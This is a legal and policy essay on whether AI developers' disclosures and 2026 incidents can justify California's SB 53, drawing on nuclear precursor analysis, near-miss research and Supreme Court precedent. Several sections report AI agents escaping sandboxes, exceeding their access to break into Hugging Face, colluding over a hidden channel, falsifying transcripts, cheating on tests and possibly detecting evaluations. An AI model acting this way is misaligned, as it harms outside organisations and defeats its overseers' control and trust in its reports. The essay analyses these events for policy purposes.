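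This selection effect affects most of the evidence from developers. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long system cards, so they supply many of the quotations that a state would use against the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised that Anthropic's August report disclosed alarming facts it had no duty to reveal. He adds the important condition that Anthropic must not be silently leaving out the worst.

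Because developers choose what to publish, a state can't use the number of admissions to rank companies by danger. A developer that publishes little and challenges the law can't fairly say that there is no evidence against its own models, since it controls whether that evidence exists. If its models perform about as well as Anthropic's on public tests, it is reasonable to expect similar dangerous abilities, though its safeguards might be better or worse. SB 53 should reduce the problem over time by making every large developer publish a risk assessment.

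### Does using the reports in court make companies less candid?

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If courts treat every frank disclosure as an admission of fault, companies have a reason to disclose less. Precautionary designations are a particular concern, because if judges counted them as proof of danger, a company's lawyers might advise it to delay strengthening its safeguards.

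Aviation and medicine faced this problem long ago, and American law deals with it in several ways.

| Type of report | Can the public read it? | Can someone use it in a legal case? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Yes | Not in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, though courts can admit the investigators' factual reports |
| Voluntary report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System | Yes, after NASA removes identifying details | The aviation regulator can't use it to punish the reporter, except over accidents and crimes |
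| Patient-safety data that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation | Generally no | Generally no, but ordinary medical records remain available |
| Critical safety incident report under SB 53 | No, but the state must publish anonymised totals from 2027 | SB 53 has no rule against it |

The voluntary aviation reporting system shows that it matters who receives the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots, started the programme in 1975. It handed the reports to NASA the next year because it thought a neutral recipient would make the programme work better. Pilots also have an incentive to report, because the FAA will normally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years.

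The medical protection, which Congress created in 2005, covers analysis that hospitals prepare for outside organisations that study errors. It does not easily cover reports that the law already requires. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's supreme court held that hospitals could not use it to withhold incident records that state law required them to keep.

SB 53 almost reverses the arrangement for air accidents. The public can read an NTSB report, but an injured passenger can't use the Board's conclusions to win damages. Under SB 53, the public can't request the incident reports that developers send to California, but the state can pass them to legislators and other agencies, and nothing in the act stops the attorney general, who enforces it, from using them. A developer therefore reports to the government that may later sue it, which is the situation the FAA wanted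 pilots to avoid. Reporting is compulsory, but companies can respond by sending short, heavily lawyered reports.

None of the aviation rules stops the government from using reports to decide what safety rules to make, which is the main purpose of an NTSB report. Citing a developer's findings to defend a safety law is much closer to this use than to a claim for damages, because the developer pays nothing and the law also binds its rivals. But the same report can be used both to defend a law and to seek damages, and a company can't know when it writes the report how it will be used. California could separate these uses by barring incident reports from damages suits while letting legislators and courts consider them when judging whether a law is necessary. Victims would lose some evidence, but they could still seek the underlying logs, just as patients can still get their medical records.

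Nobody has measured how much the legal use of AI developers' disclosures discourages them from disclosing more. Anthropic warned about litigation in the same filing as its admissions, so fear of litigation did not stop it from making them. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August, but California alleges that the company later answered subpoenas with little beyond public material. It would be useful to check whether system cards become shorter or vaguer now that California has sued.

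The law also penalises some omissions and misleading statements. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Since November, Anthropic's shareholders have also been able to sue over misleading public statements, which could include system cards, if they can show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

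### What makes a developer's account more reliable

Outside replication, such as SecureBio's tests of Astra, helps most with claims about what a model can do, but it requires access to the model. The UK's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Companies can stop giving voluntary access when they are in a hurry, so a court should ask whether the outside testers saw the finished model.

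Replication doesn't reveal what a company left out. Embedded evaluators might, because these outsiders work inside the company and could see tests it chose not to publish. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as keeping that promise but making the rest of Amodei's plan to slow AI development depend on the whole industry. Evaluators would add most if they could publish without the company's approval. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI came close to this, within the limits OpenAI set.

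An admission is more credible if it hurts the company and the company could have kept quiet. Anthropic's disclosure of its July breaches meets both conditions, since the victims it had contacted had noticed nothing. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face was also damaging but less voluntary, because Hugging Face's own investigation already pointed to OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, drawing on Reuters, quotes a useful admission from the prospectus that models' possible awareness of tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This undercuts Anthropic's own "low" verdicts and is more specific than most of the warnings around it.

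Agreement between rivals is good evidence only if their interests differ. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for a slower pace in September 2026, but all three run companies that could benefit from seeming both powerful and responsible. A test of a competitor's product is more informative because the tester has a reason to look for faults. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests in simulations, as a competitor might be expected to say. It also reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. That finding deserves more weight because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it.

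## Do incidents short of catastrophe show a risk of catastrophe?

A company that challenges an AI safety law could accept every fact about the 2026 incidents and still deny that they help the state. The break-ins were costly for a few organisations, but SB 53 is about mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. The company's argument would run like this:

1. AI incidents have so far done limited harm.
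2. A catastrophe would take further steps that no incident has completed.
3. Small accidents predict large ones only if they share the same causes.
4. The incidents are therefore evidence of small harms only.

The three premises are broadly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An event can go part of the way to a disaster, from the same causes, and then stop. Safety engineers call this a precursor. The 2026 break-ins are fairly good precursors of a catastrophe in which AI agents escape their developer's control and attack computer systems that people depend on, but they are almost no evidence about a biological attack. Nobody has measured how likely the remaining steps are for either kind of catastrophe.

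### What the objection gets right

A state gains nothing by disputing that the harm has been limited, since nobody has reported an injury from the break-ins.

To cause a catastrophe, an agent inside Hugging Face's network would still have had to find a system whose failure could kill people or destroy a billion dollars of property, get into it and make it fail before anyone cut the agent off.

But some real disasters came shortly after incidents that hurt nobody and would have taken further steps to become catastrophes. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at low power and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile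 Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

The idea that lesser incidents show a risk of catastrophe goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these figures as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top. If they were right, a state could count AI incidents and infer the risk of a catastrophe from the total.

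Later work has cast doubt on Heinrich's pyramid. The safety consultant Fred Manuele looked for the records behind Heinrich's figures and could not find them. In 1992, Simo Salminen and colleagues compared fatal and non-fatal workplace accidents in Finland and concluded that they had different causes. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that American airlines with more minor incidents in the 1990s had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths.

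The pyramid can mislead, as the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery shows. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its American refineries were safe. That rate mostly tracks injuries such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with the risk of a tower overflowing with fuel, as one did at Texas City.

A company would be right to reject any argument for catastrophic risk based on the number of entries in an incident database. Hundreds of deepfake scams are no more informative about the risk of losing control of an AI system than workers' cut fingers are about the risk of an explosion at a plant. The state has to identify particular incidents and show that their causes could also produce a catastrophe.

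The July attack on Hugging Face passes this test reasonably well. A flawed sandbox, exposed login credentials, agents that knowingly went beyond their task and a warning that staff did not act on could all contribute to a much larger attack. The unsolvable exercises, which prompted many of the agents to cheat, are more specific to testing, although people outside laboratories also give agents tasks that the agents can't complete.

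None of these causes would help a terrorist group grow a virus. The lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters comes closest to being a precursor to that kind of catastrophe, because a filter failure is one of the things that would have to go wrong.

### Why "AI as Normal Technology" makes the objection stronger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, written before the 2026 incidents, they argue that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology that people can keep under control. They accept that AI can do harm, but say that what a model can do in a test reveals little about whether a disaster will follow.

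One reason is that the danger usually lies outside the model. In their example of a phishing attack on a company employee, the attacker uses AI to read social media profiles, choose a target and write a persuasive email, and none of these tasks is malicious in itself. The model can't tell whether it is writing for a fraudster or a marketing department, so training it to refuse won't work well. Existing email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two authors, applies this argument to biology. An attacker who gets good advice from a chatbot still has to buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and a government can obstruct each of those steps.

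Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They use the word to mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could tell us. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements later settled whether it would hit. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation will probably not reveal whether one is coming.

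They also expect misbehaving systems to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with something important. On this view, the July attack is reassuring because the agent's misbehavior came to light during testing, in a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

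Finally, they argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident from millions of past ones, and a poker player can calculate odds because the rules are exact. AI catastrophe has neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements and differ by orders of magnitude.

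The argument about early failure has held up least well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access that no one had given them. They harmed an outsider during testing, the stage that should have protected outsiders. Shutdown was not immediate either, since OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests after earlier escapes.

A speculative risk can still be large. While astronomers were still measuring YR4, anyone planning a response was right to use the 2% figure. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, rejects the idea that policymakers can label some risks "speculative" and then give them less priority. Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition of "speculative" also makes incidents valuable, since they are the further observations that could settle the question. Before July, it was reasonable to doubt that agents would knowingly leave their assigned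 task and cooperate to break into a company, but it no longer is.

Their point about defences outside the model is harder to answer. The later essay notes that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are freely available, and that defenders came to rely on them. But it also concedes that attackers can cause harm before slow-moving organisations adopt AI. It points out that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites in the internet's early history, and predicts that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk during the transition to AI. A catastrophe could happen in such a period even if defenders eventually gained the advantage.

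A company should be careful about citing Narayanan and Kapoor against SB 53. They mainly argue against restrictions on who can have powerful AI, such as licensing. They list transparency requirements for developers and adverse-event reporting among the policies that would help whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no set of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem because core meltdowns are so rare, and they dealt with it by studying accidents that almost happened, or "precursors". In 1978 an expert committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors as they appeared, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The commission set up its programme in 1979, shortly after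 the Three Mile Island accident.

The programme starts from reports that plant operators must file, of which there were 165 in 2024. A contractor screened out 141, and the commission's analysts studied the other 24. They identified ten precursors that year, nine from the reports and one from an inspection (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

The analysts score each event with a computer model of the plant where it happened. If a plant lost its outside power supply, they enter that loss in the model as having happened and mark any equipment that was broken or under repair as failed. The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged.

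If a safeguard was out of action but nothing else went wrong, the analysts calculate how much the outage raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Any event that scores at least 1 in a million generally counts as a precursor. The commission reports those that score at least 1 in 1,000 to Congress.

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| South Texas 1 loses outside power and its backup systems start, July 2024 | 4 in a million |
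| Catawba 2 loses outside power with a backup generator out of service, 1996 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Davis-Besse has a corroded reactor vessel head and other faults, 2002 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Davis-Besse loses its normal water supply to the steam generators, and an operator's error cuts off the emergency supply, 1985 | 1 in 100 |

None of these cases ended in a meltdown, so ranking them by outcome alone would treat them as equal, but their scores differ by a factor of 2,500. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* shows that high scores are rare. Of the 63,005 events and conditions that the commission evaluated from 1969 to 2005, only 262 scored above 1 in a million and 26 above 1 in 1,000. Three scored above 1 in 10, including a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

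In an AI case, this method supports the state's claim that an event can be strong evidence of danger even if it hurt nobody. It also supports a company's objection to treating every glitch as a near miss, because the commission screens out most reports at the first stage.

The method also suits a dispute about an industry-wide law. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the commission designed the programme to estimate the risk from all operating plants over a period, rather than from each plant. A state defending SB 53 would not need to prove that the company suing it is close to a disaster.

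### Which steps have AI systems completed?

An AI version would have to list the steps to a catastrophe and identify which ones an incident completed. The table does this for a catastrophe in which agents escape control and attack computer systems.

| Step | Evidence from 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to break into defended systems | Agents got into Hugging Face's live systems; OpenAI's Astra defeated one hardened browser and one hardened operating system in a laboratory | Success against many critical systems whose defenders are watching |
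| Acting without human direction | The attack on Hugging Face ran from start to finish without a person guiding it | Agents choosing a harmful goal that no task gave them a reason to pursue |
| Evading control | Agents escaped their sandbox, used a hidden channel to cooperate and falsified parts of some transcripts | Success against the safeguards on public products, or against people trying to shut them down |
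| Reaching a very large scale | None; the largest attack stayed within a few organisations | Simultaneous damage to many organisations, or to one that millions depend on |
| Causing deaths or massive destruction | None | Any link from a break-in to physical harm |
| Human response fails | None; OpenAI was slow, but Hugging Face detected the attack and removed the agents | An attack that continues after defenders know about it |

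The evidence on autonomy is the most open to dispute. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, but the agents were still trying to get a good test score. An agent can cause a catastrophe without intending to, but an agent aiming only for a good score would presumably have less reason to attack a power grid.

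The incidents fall furthest short of catastrophe in death and destruction. The false homicide report to the Philadelphia police came closer to physical harm than any of the break-ins did. To show that computer intrusions can cause physical damage, a state would have to rely on attacks by human hackers, who have already cut off electricity in Ukraine.

A biological attack requires different steps, and none of them occurred in the break-ins. The relevant evidence is Anthropic's finding about known weapons, which concerns knowledge, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, which concerns practical skill.

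Listing the steps is much easier than scoring them. A reactor has a fixed design, and engineers know how often its pumps and valves fail. AI models change every few months, so a score for last year's model may be out of date. An AI agent, unlike a stuck valve, may also try a different route when it meets an obstacle.

Attempts so far to grade AI near misses produce categories rather than probabilities. Gomez and colleagues built a test in which one criterion is whether a narrowly averted incident revealed a failure that could affect other systems. They rated a security hole in a platform for AI agents, which had done little damage but could have done a lot, as "alert". They rated an alleged plot to use the poison ricin as "discard", meaning that it needed no international response. A near miss can therefore be discarded by a system designed for a different purpose.

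Tests can supply some of the missing probabilities. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts on the UK's simulated company network, which gives a measured chance of completing part of the path to catastrophe, though only against a network that nobody was defending.

### Do contained incidents show that the defences work?

None of the 2026 break-ins ended in disaster, so a company could argue that they show how well society copes. The argument has some merit, because a near miss is some evidence that whatever stopped it works.

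In the July attack, OpenAI's defences failed before Hugging Face's security team stopped the agents. A state could fairly argue that most of the available protection had failed. OpenAI could fairly reply that the last layer was a normal security team, which many organisations have. But many others don't, and the same agents might have lasted much longer inside a small hospital.

Defences do not explain the limited harm in every incident. No known intervention stopped Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company. The damage was small because the target was small, so this case is not evidence that defences work.

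The agents also ran without OpenAI's public safeguards, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms. So neither a company nor a state can cite the July incident as proof that those safeguards work or fail.

The precursor method deals with this disagreement better than either slogan. It counts the failed defences as failures, leaves the other defences' chances of failing unchanged, and reflects both in the score.

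### Why people misread near misses

People tend to take too much comfort from a lucky escape. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University had participants read about a manager who took shortcuts on an unmanned spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and was saved from failure only by luck in a third. Participants judged the lucky manager nearly as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

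In another experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on through a dust storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. Foam broke off the fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance issue. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*. OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July, after earlier escapes had done no serious harm, looks similar, although the published chronology does not include its staff's reasoning.

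Tinsley, Dillon and their colleague Matthew Cronin later found, however, in experiments about hurricanes, that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss made clear how easily it could have gone wrong. Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk after its July breaches, so at least one developer has treated a near miss as a warning. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted OpenAI to release far more details about the attack on Hugging Face "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face*).

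These experiments are a reason not to assume that an event was safe just because it ended well, but they don't show that AI near misses will lead to a catastrophe. A judge could also overestimate the risk of disaster, because a dramatic story about 700 agents attacking a company is easy to remember.

### Illustration 1: a clean record

There is a statistical limit to how much a company could prove by pointing out that people have used advanced AI billions of times without a catastrophe.

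Suppose that each use has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that *n* independent uses have all ended safely. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving the equation gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs, and none caused a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3/141,006, or about 1 in 47,000 runs. At that rate, another 141,006 runs would produce about three catastrophes. The same is true for any number of runs *n*, because 3/*n* times *n* is always 3. A year without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out one the next year, even if people used AI a trillion times. Showing that the annual chance is below 1% would take about 300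 years without a catastrophe.

The 3/*n* figure is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero, so a clean record doesn't help the state either. Abraham and colleagues make the same point about harms nobody has yet recorded, which they describe as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". The rule also assumes the trials are alike, and a safe year with weaker models is less informative about a year with stronger ones.

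### Illustration 2: eight precursors a year

Suppose that AI produces eight precursors a year. The number is invented, but it is close to the nuclear industry's rate, since the NRC counted 74 from 2015 to 2024. The annual risk is the number of precursors multiplied by the chance that each one would have ended in catastrophe.

| Chance that each precursor ends in catastrophe | Expected catastrophes | Chance of at least one in ten years |
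|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One every 125 years | 7.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | One every 12,500 years | 0.08% |

Both sides could agree about every incident and still give estimates of catastrophic risk that differ by a factor of a hundred. The argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is given such incidents, and no one has measured that probability for AI.

Modest differences of opinion can produce a disagreement this large. Suppose a contained break-in would need three more failures to become a catastrophe. If each failure has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. If each has a 1 in 46 chance, it is about 1 in 100,000. Two experts with these estimates differ less than fivefold on each step but about a hundredfold on the result.

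Treating the steps as unrelated can also give the wrong answer. The Browns Ferry fire scored so high because it burned through the cables that controlled several safety systems at once. Similarly, an agent skilled enough to get out of a sandbox is probably better than average at getting into whatever it attacks next, so multiplying average failure rates will underestimate the danger from that agent.

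Two of the 74 precursors in the nuclear data account for about 65% of the total risk, so each contributes, on average, about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. So a state choosing its evidence would do better to explain one or two incidents in which very little prevented the agents from causing serious harm than to list 80 incidents.

### Illustration 3: how far should one incident change someone's mind?

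Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that AI agents will escape control and cause a catastrophe within 20 years, and a believer thinks there is a 50% chance. Then both learn about the attack on Hugging Face.

Under Bayes' rule, each of them should multiply their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing such an incident if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In an invented example, the sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 99, and an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening by now if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The ratio is then 3, so the sceptic's odds rise to 3 to 99, a probability of 2.9%.

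| Likelihood ratio | Sceptic, starting at 1% | Believer, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely in both worlds) | 1% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 91% |

One incident should not convince a sceptic at any of these ratios. But a sceptic whose estimate doesn't change at all is making the strong claim that the ratio is exactly 1, and should be able to explain why this incident would be just as likely if agents were safe as if they were dangerous.

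The two sides disagree mainly about the ratio. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that they would expect buggy software in a badly isolated test from a normal technology, so the ratio is close to 1. The other side could answer that people who worry about AI had predicted this kind of event. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, quotes Hugging Face's statement that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario "the industry has been forecasting". A correct forecast raises the ratio only if sceptics had forecast something different, and many had made no clear prediction.

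Containment of the attack lowers the ratio. If half of such attacks in the dangerous world would have gone on to do far more damage, and hardly any in the safe world would have, a ratio of 3 falls to about 1.5. The contained attack is then weaker evidence of danger, but still evidence, because the ratio is above 1.

Further incidents would keep raising the sceptic's estimate only if they were independent. Five such incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise it from 1% to 71%. The Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches shared a contractor, so together they may count as little more than one incident. The ratio would be much higher for an incident that involved a public product with its safeguards on, at an organisation whose defenders knew about the attack and still could not stop it, because a sceptic would not expect that to happen.

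## Can a harm that has not happened count as real in court?

Sometimes it can. In 2010 and 2025, the Supreme Court upheld federal laws that the government defended on national security grounds, although the government could not show that the activity it was restricting had led to the harm it feared. In 2000 and 2011, the Court struck down laws on sexual programmes on cable television and violent video games because the evidence of harm was too weak. A state defending an AI safety law has better evidence than the governments that lost, but it lacks some of the advantages the federal government had in the two cases it won. The strength of the state's case depends largely on which harm it says it wants to prevent.

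### Predictions about terrorism and Chinese spying

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that makes it a crime to give foreign terrorist groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. The PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people, but the majority cited no attack that this kind of training had helped to bring about.

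The government filled that gap with a 1996 congressional finding that any contribution to a terrorist group helps its crimes, and with a State Department official's affidavit that such groups do not keep their peaceful and violent work separate. Six justices accepted this, reasoning that the PKK could use negotiations to buy time before new attacks, or use the training to obtain aid money and spend it on violence. The majority wrote that in this field the government often has to act on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". It said it was deferring to the government on the facts, not on the meaning of the First Amendment.

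Justice Breyer and two others dissented. He wanted specific evidence "rather than general assertion", according to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO. Cole (2013), who argued the case for the plaintiffs, draws a related lesson from the Court's early free-speech rulings, which is that public debate needs strict limits on the government's power to criminalise speech for the harm it might cause. That objection has less force against SB 53, which does not criminalise speech and requires companies to publish more.

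In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an act that required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose its American users. The government feared that China would obtain the personal data of 170 million Americans. The government could show how much data TikTok collected, that Chinese law requires companies to hand over data on request, and that China had spent years gathering data on Americans by other means. It did not show that China had ever used ByteDance to get American users' data.

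TikTok argued that China was unlikely to compel it to hand over user data because China had better ways to spy. The Court answered that courts owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", and that TikTok had given no reason to think Congress's prediction was unreasonable. The government did not have to say how likely the harm was. The Court relied only on the public record, without considering the classified evidence the government had filed.

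Wang and Lee (2026) argue that invoking national security lowers the amount of evidence a court demands, and that the TikTok act was the first case in which courts applied this kind of deference to a major digital platform. National security is only part of the explanation, because the justices took the rule about Congress's predictions from *Turner*, a cable television case that had nothing to do with national security. They then added the national security deference from *Humanitarian Law Project*. A state may be able to claim deference under *Turner* without the national security deference.

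The Court also stressed that its TikTok ruling was narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry.

### Evidence the Court rejected

*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) concerned cable channels that showed sexual programmes. Imperfect scrambling sometimes let pictures or sound reach homes that had not subscribed, a problem known as signal bleed. Congress required cable operators to block these channels completely or show them only late at night, and most operators chose late night.

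The government had a handful of complaints and an expert's estimate that signal bleed could reach homes with 29.5 million children. But it had no survey of how many homes actually received it, and no proof of how likely a child was to see a recognisable image. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that the government need not compile a 10,000-page record or delay acting on a real problem, but must offer "more than anecdote and supposition". The government also had a less restrictive option, since another part of the same act let any household ask its cable company to block a channel.

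A lawyer who defended SB 53 with the total from an incident database would face the same objection as the expert's 29.5 million.

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) concerned a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychological studies, which mostly showed a correlation between playing such games and small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes afterwards. One of the state's own experts had found effects of about the same size from cartoons. The state admitted that it could not prove a direct causal link, but argued that legislators could make a prediction from competing studies, as Congress had in *Turner*.

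Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the comparison to *Turner*, which had applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that did not depend on the content of speech. California's burden under strict scrutiny was much higher. Scalia wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state "bears the risk of uncertainty."

### How much does the standard of review explain?

The table separates what the government could prove in each case from what it asked the Court to infer.

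| Case | Standard of review | What the government could prove | What it asked the Court to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanitarian Law Project* | Stricter than intermediate scrutiny | The groups had killed many people | Peaceful training would help them kill more | Upheld |
| *TikTok* | Intermediate | TikTok held the data, and China collected such data elsewhere | China would demand TikTok's data | Upheld |
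| *Playboy* | Strict | Some homes received signal bleed | Many children were seeing it | Struck down |
| *Brown* | Strict | Games had small, brief effects | Games cause lasting harm to minors | Struck down |

The standard of review explains a good deal, since the government lost both cases under strict scrutiny and won the one under intermediate scrutiny. But in *Humanitarian Law Project*, the justices applied a demanding test and the government still won by relying on a prediction. The appeals court in the TikTok case also assumed that strict scrutiny applied, but still upheld the act.

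The plausibility of the prediction seems to explain much of the remaining difference between the cases. In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), which upheld a state's limits on campaign donations, the Court said that the evidence a government needs varies with the "novelty and plausibility" of its justification. It was easy to believe that a terrorist group might misuse help, or that a government known for collecting data might want more. Scalia, by contrast, pointed out that earlier generations had blamed crime novels, films and comic books for corrupting the young.

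A challenger would compare AI catastrophe to earlier false alarms, such as the one over comic books. The state could answer that AI systems, unlike comic books, have broken into servers. But the claim of catastrophe is novel, so under *Shrink Missouri* the state should expect to need more evidence than Missouri did. Missouri needed little more than a legislator's affidavit, newspaper reports of suspicious donations and a public vote in favour of limits.

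### California's dispute over social media feeds

Courts are now considering the same questions in litigation over SB 976, California's 2024 law on social media addiction. The law bars companies from showing minors feeds that software has personalised using their data, unless a parent consents. It also changes the default settings on minors' accounts. The legislature found that about 95% of people aged 13 to 17 use social media and more than a third use it constantly. It also relied on a US Surgeon General's report that linked heavy use to poor sleep, depression and self-harm.

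These findings would be vulnerable under *Brown*. The usage figures show that many children could be affected, but not that anything is harming them, and much of the research on social media and mental health is correlational.

So far, courts have decided most of the case without testing that evidence. In its 2025 decision, the Ninth Circuit considered two default settings that California defended with the same interest and findings. The rule that hides like counts failed strict scrutiny, while the rule that makes minors' accounts private passed intermediate scrutiny because the judges thought it "logically serves" children's mental health by reducing their screen time. They cited no studies for that step. Since the evidence of harm was the same for both rules, the outcomes differed because of the standard of review and the less restrictive options available for like counts.

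The appeals court did not decide whether the restrictions on feeds were constitutional. It said that whether a feed is speech depends on how each company's software works, so the companies would have to take part themselves. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) gives this as the company's reason for suing that November. TikTok and Google also sued.

Judge Edward Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused on 5 August to block California's restrictions on feeds. He found that the companies had not shown that their feeds express a message, because the software shows each user what it predicts they will like. He called the result "a mirror" of the users' own interests. In the Ninth Circuit, a government has to justify a law only after the challenger makes a plausible claim that it restricts speech, so California defeated the motions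 without having to prove that feeds harm children.

This shortcut would not help a state defend SB 53, because publishing a safety framework is plainly speech. It might help a state that regulated what AI models do, though the comparison between chatbots and feeds is weak. Both respond to the user, but a chatbot's answer also contains new sentences and often reflects rules its developer wrote.

Critics of Davila's ruling want the courts to consider users' rights as well as the companies'. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, says the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they enjoy. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a similar argument by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with the companies or their users that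 the restrictions burden speech, California will have to defend its evidence.

Some of that evidence would resemble AI developers' findings about their own models. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supports the law, says the law followed leaks and whistleblower reports showing that social media companies knew their feeds were bad for users. California could also cite trials and settlements. The Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* reports that in March 2026 a jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube were addictive by design, and that Meta later agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by states. The verdict is evidence that the products harmed one person, but it does not isolate the effect of personalised feeds. The settlement is also limited as evidence, because companies settle for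 many reasons.

The dispute will probably run well into 2027. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila also refused to suspend the restrictions during the appeal, because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm. The Ninth Circuit will probably hear the case in the spring, according to the Los Angeles Times. The three companies have also sued over AB 1709, a newer California law that bars recommended content and autoplay for under-16s. AB 1709 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day SB 976 starts requiring companies to determine which users are minors.

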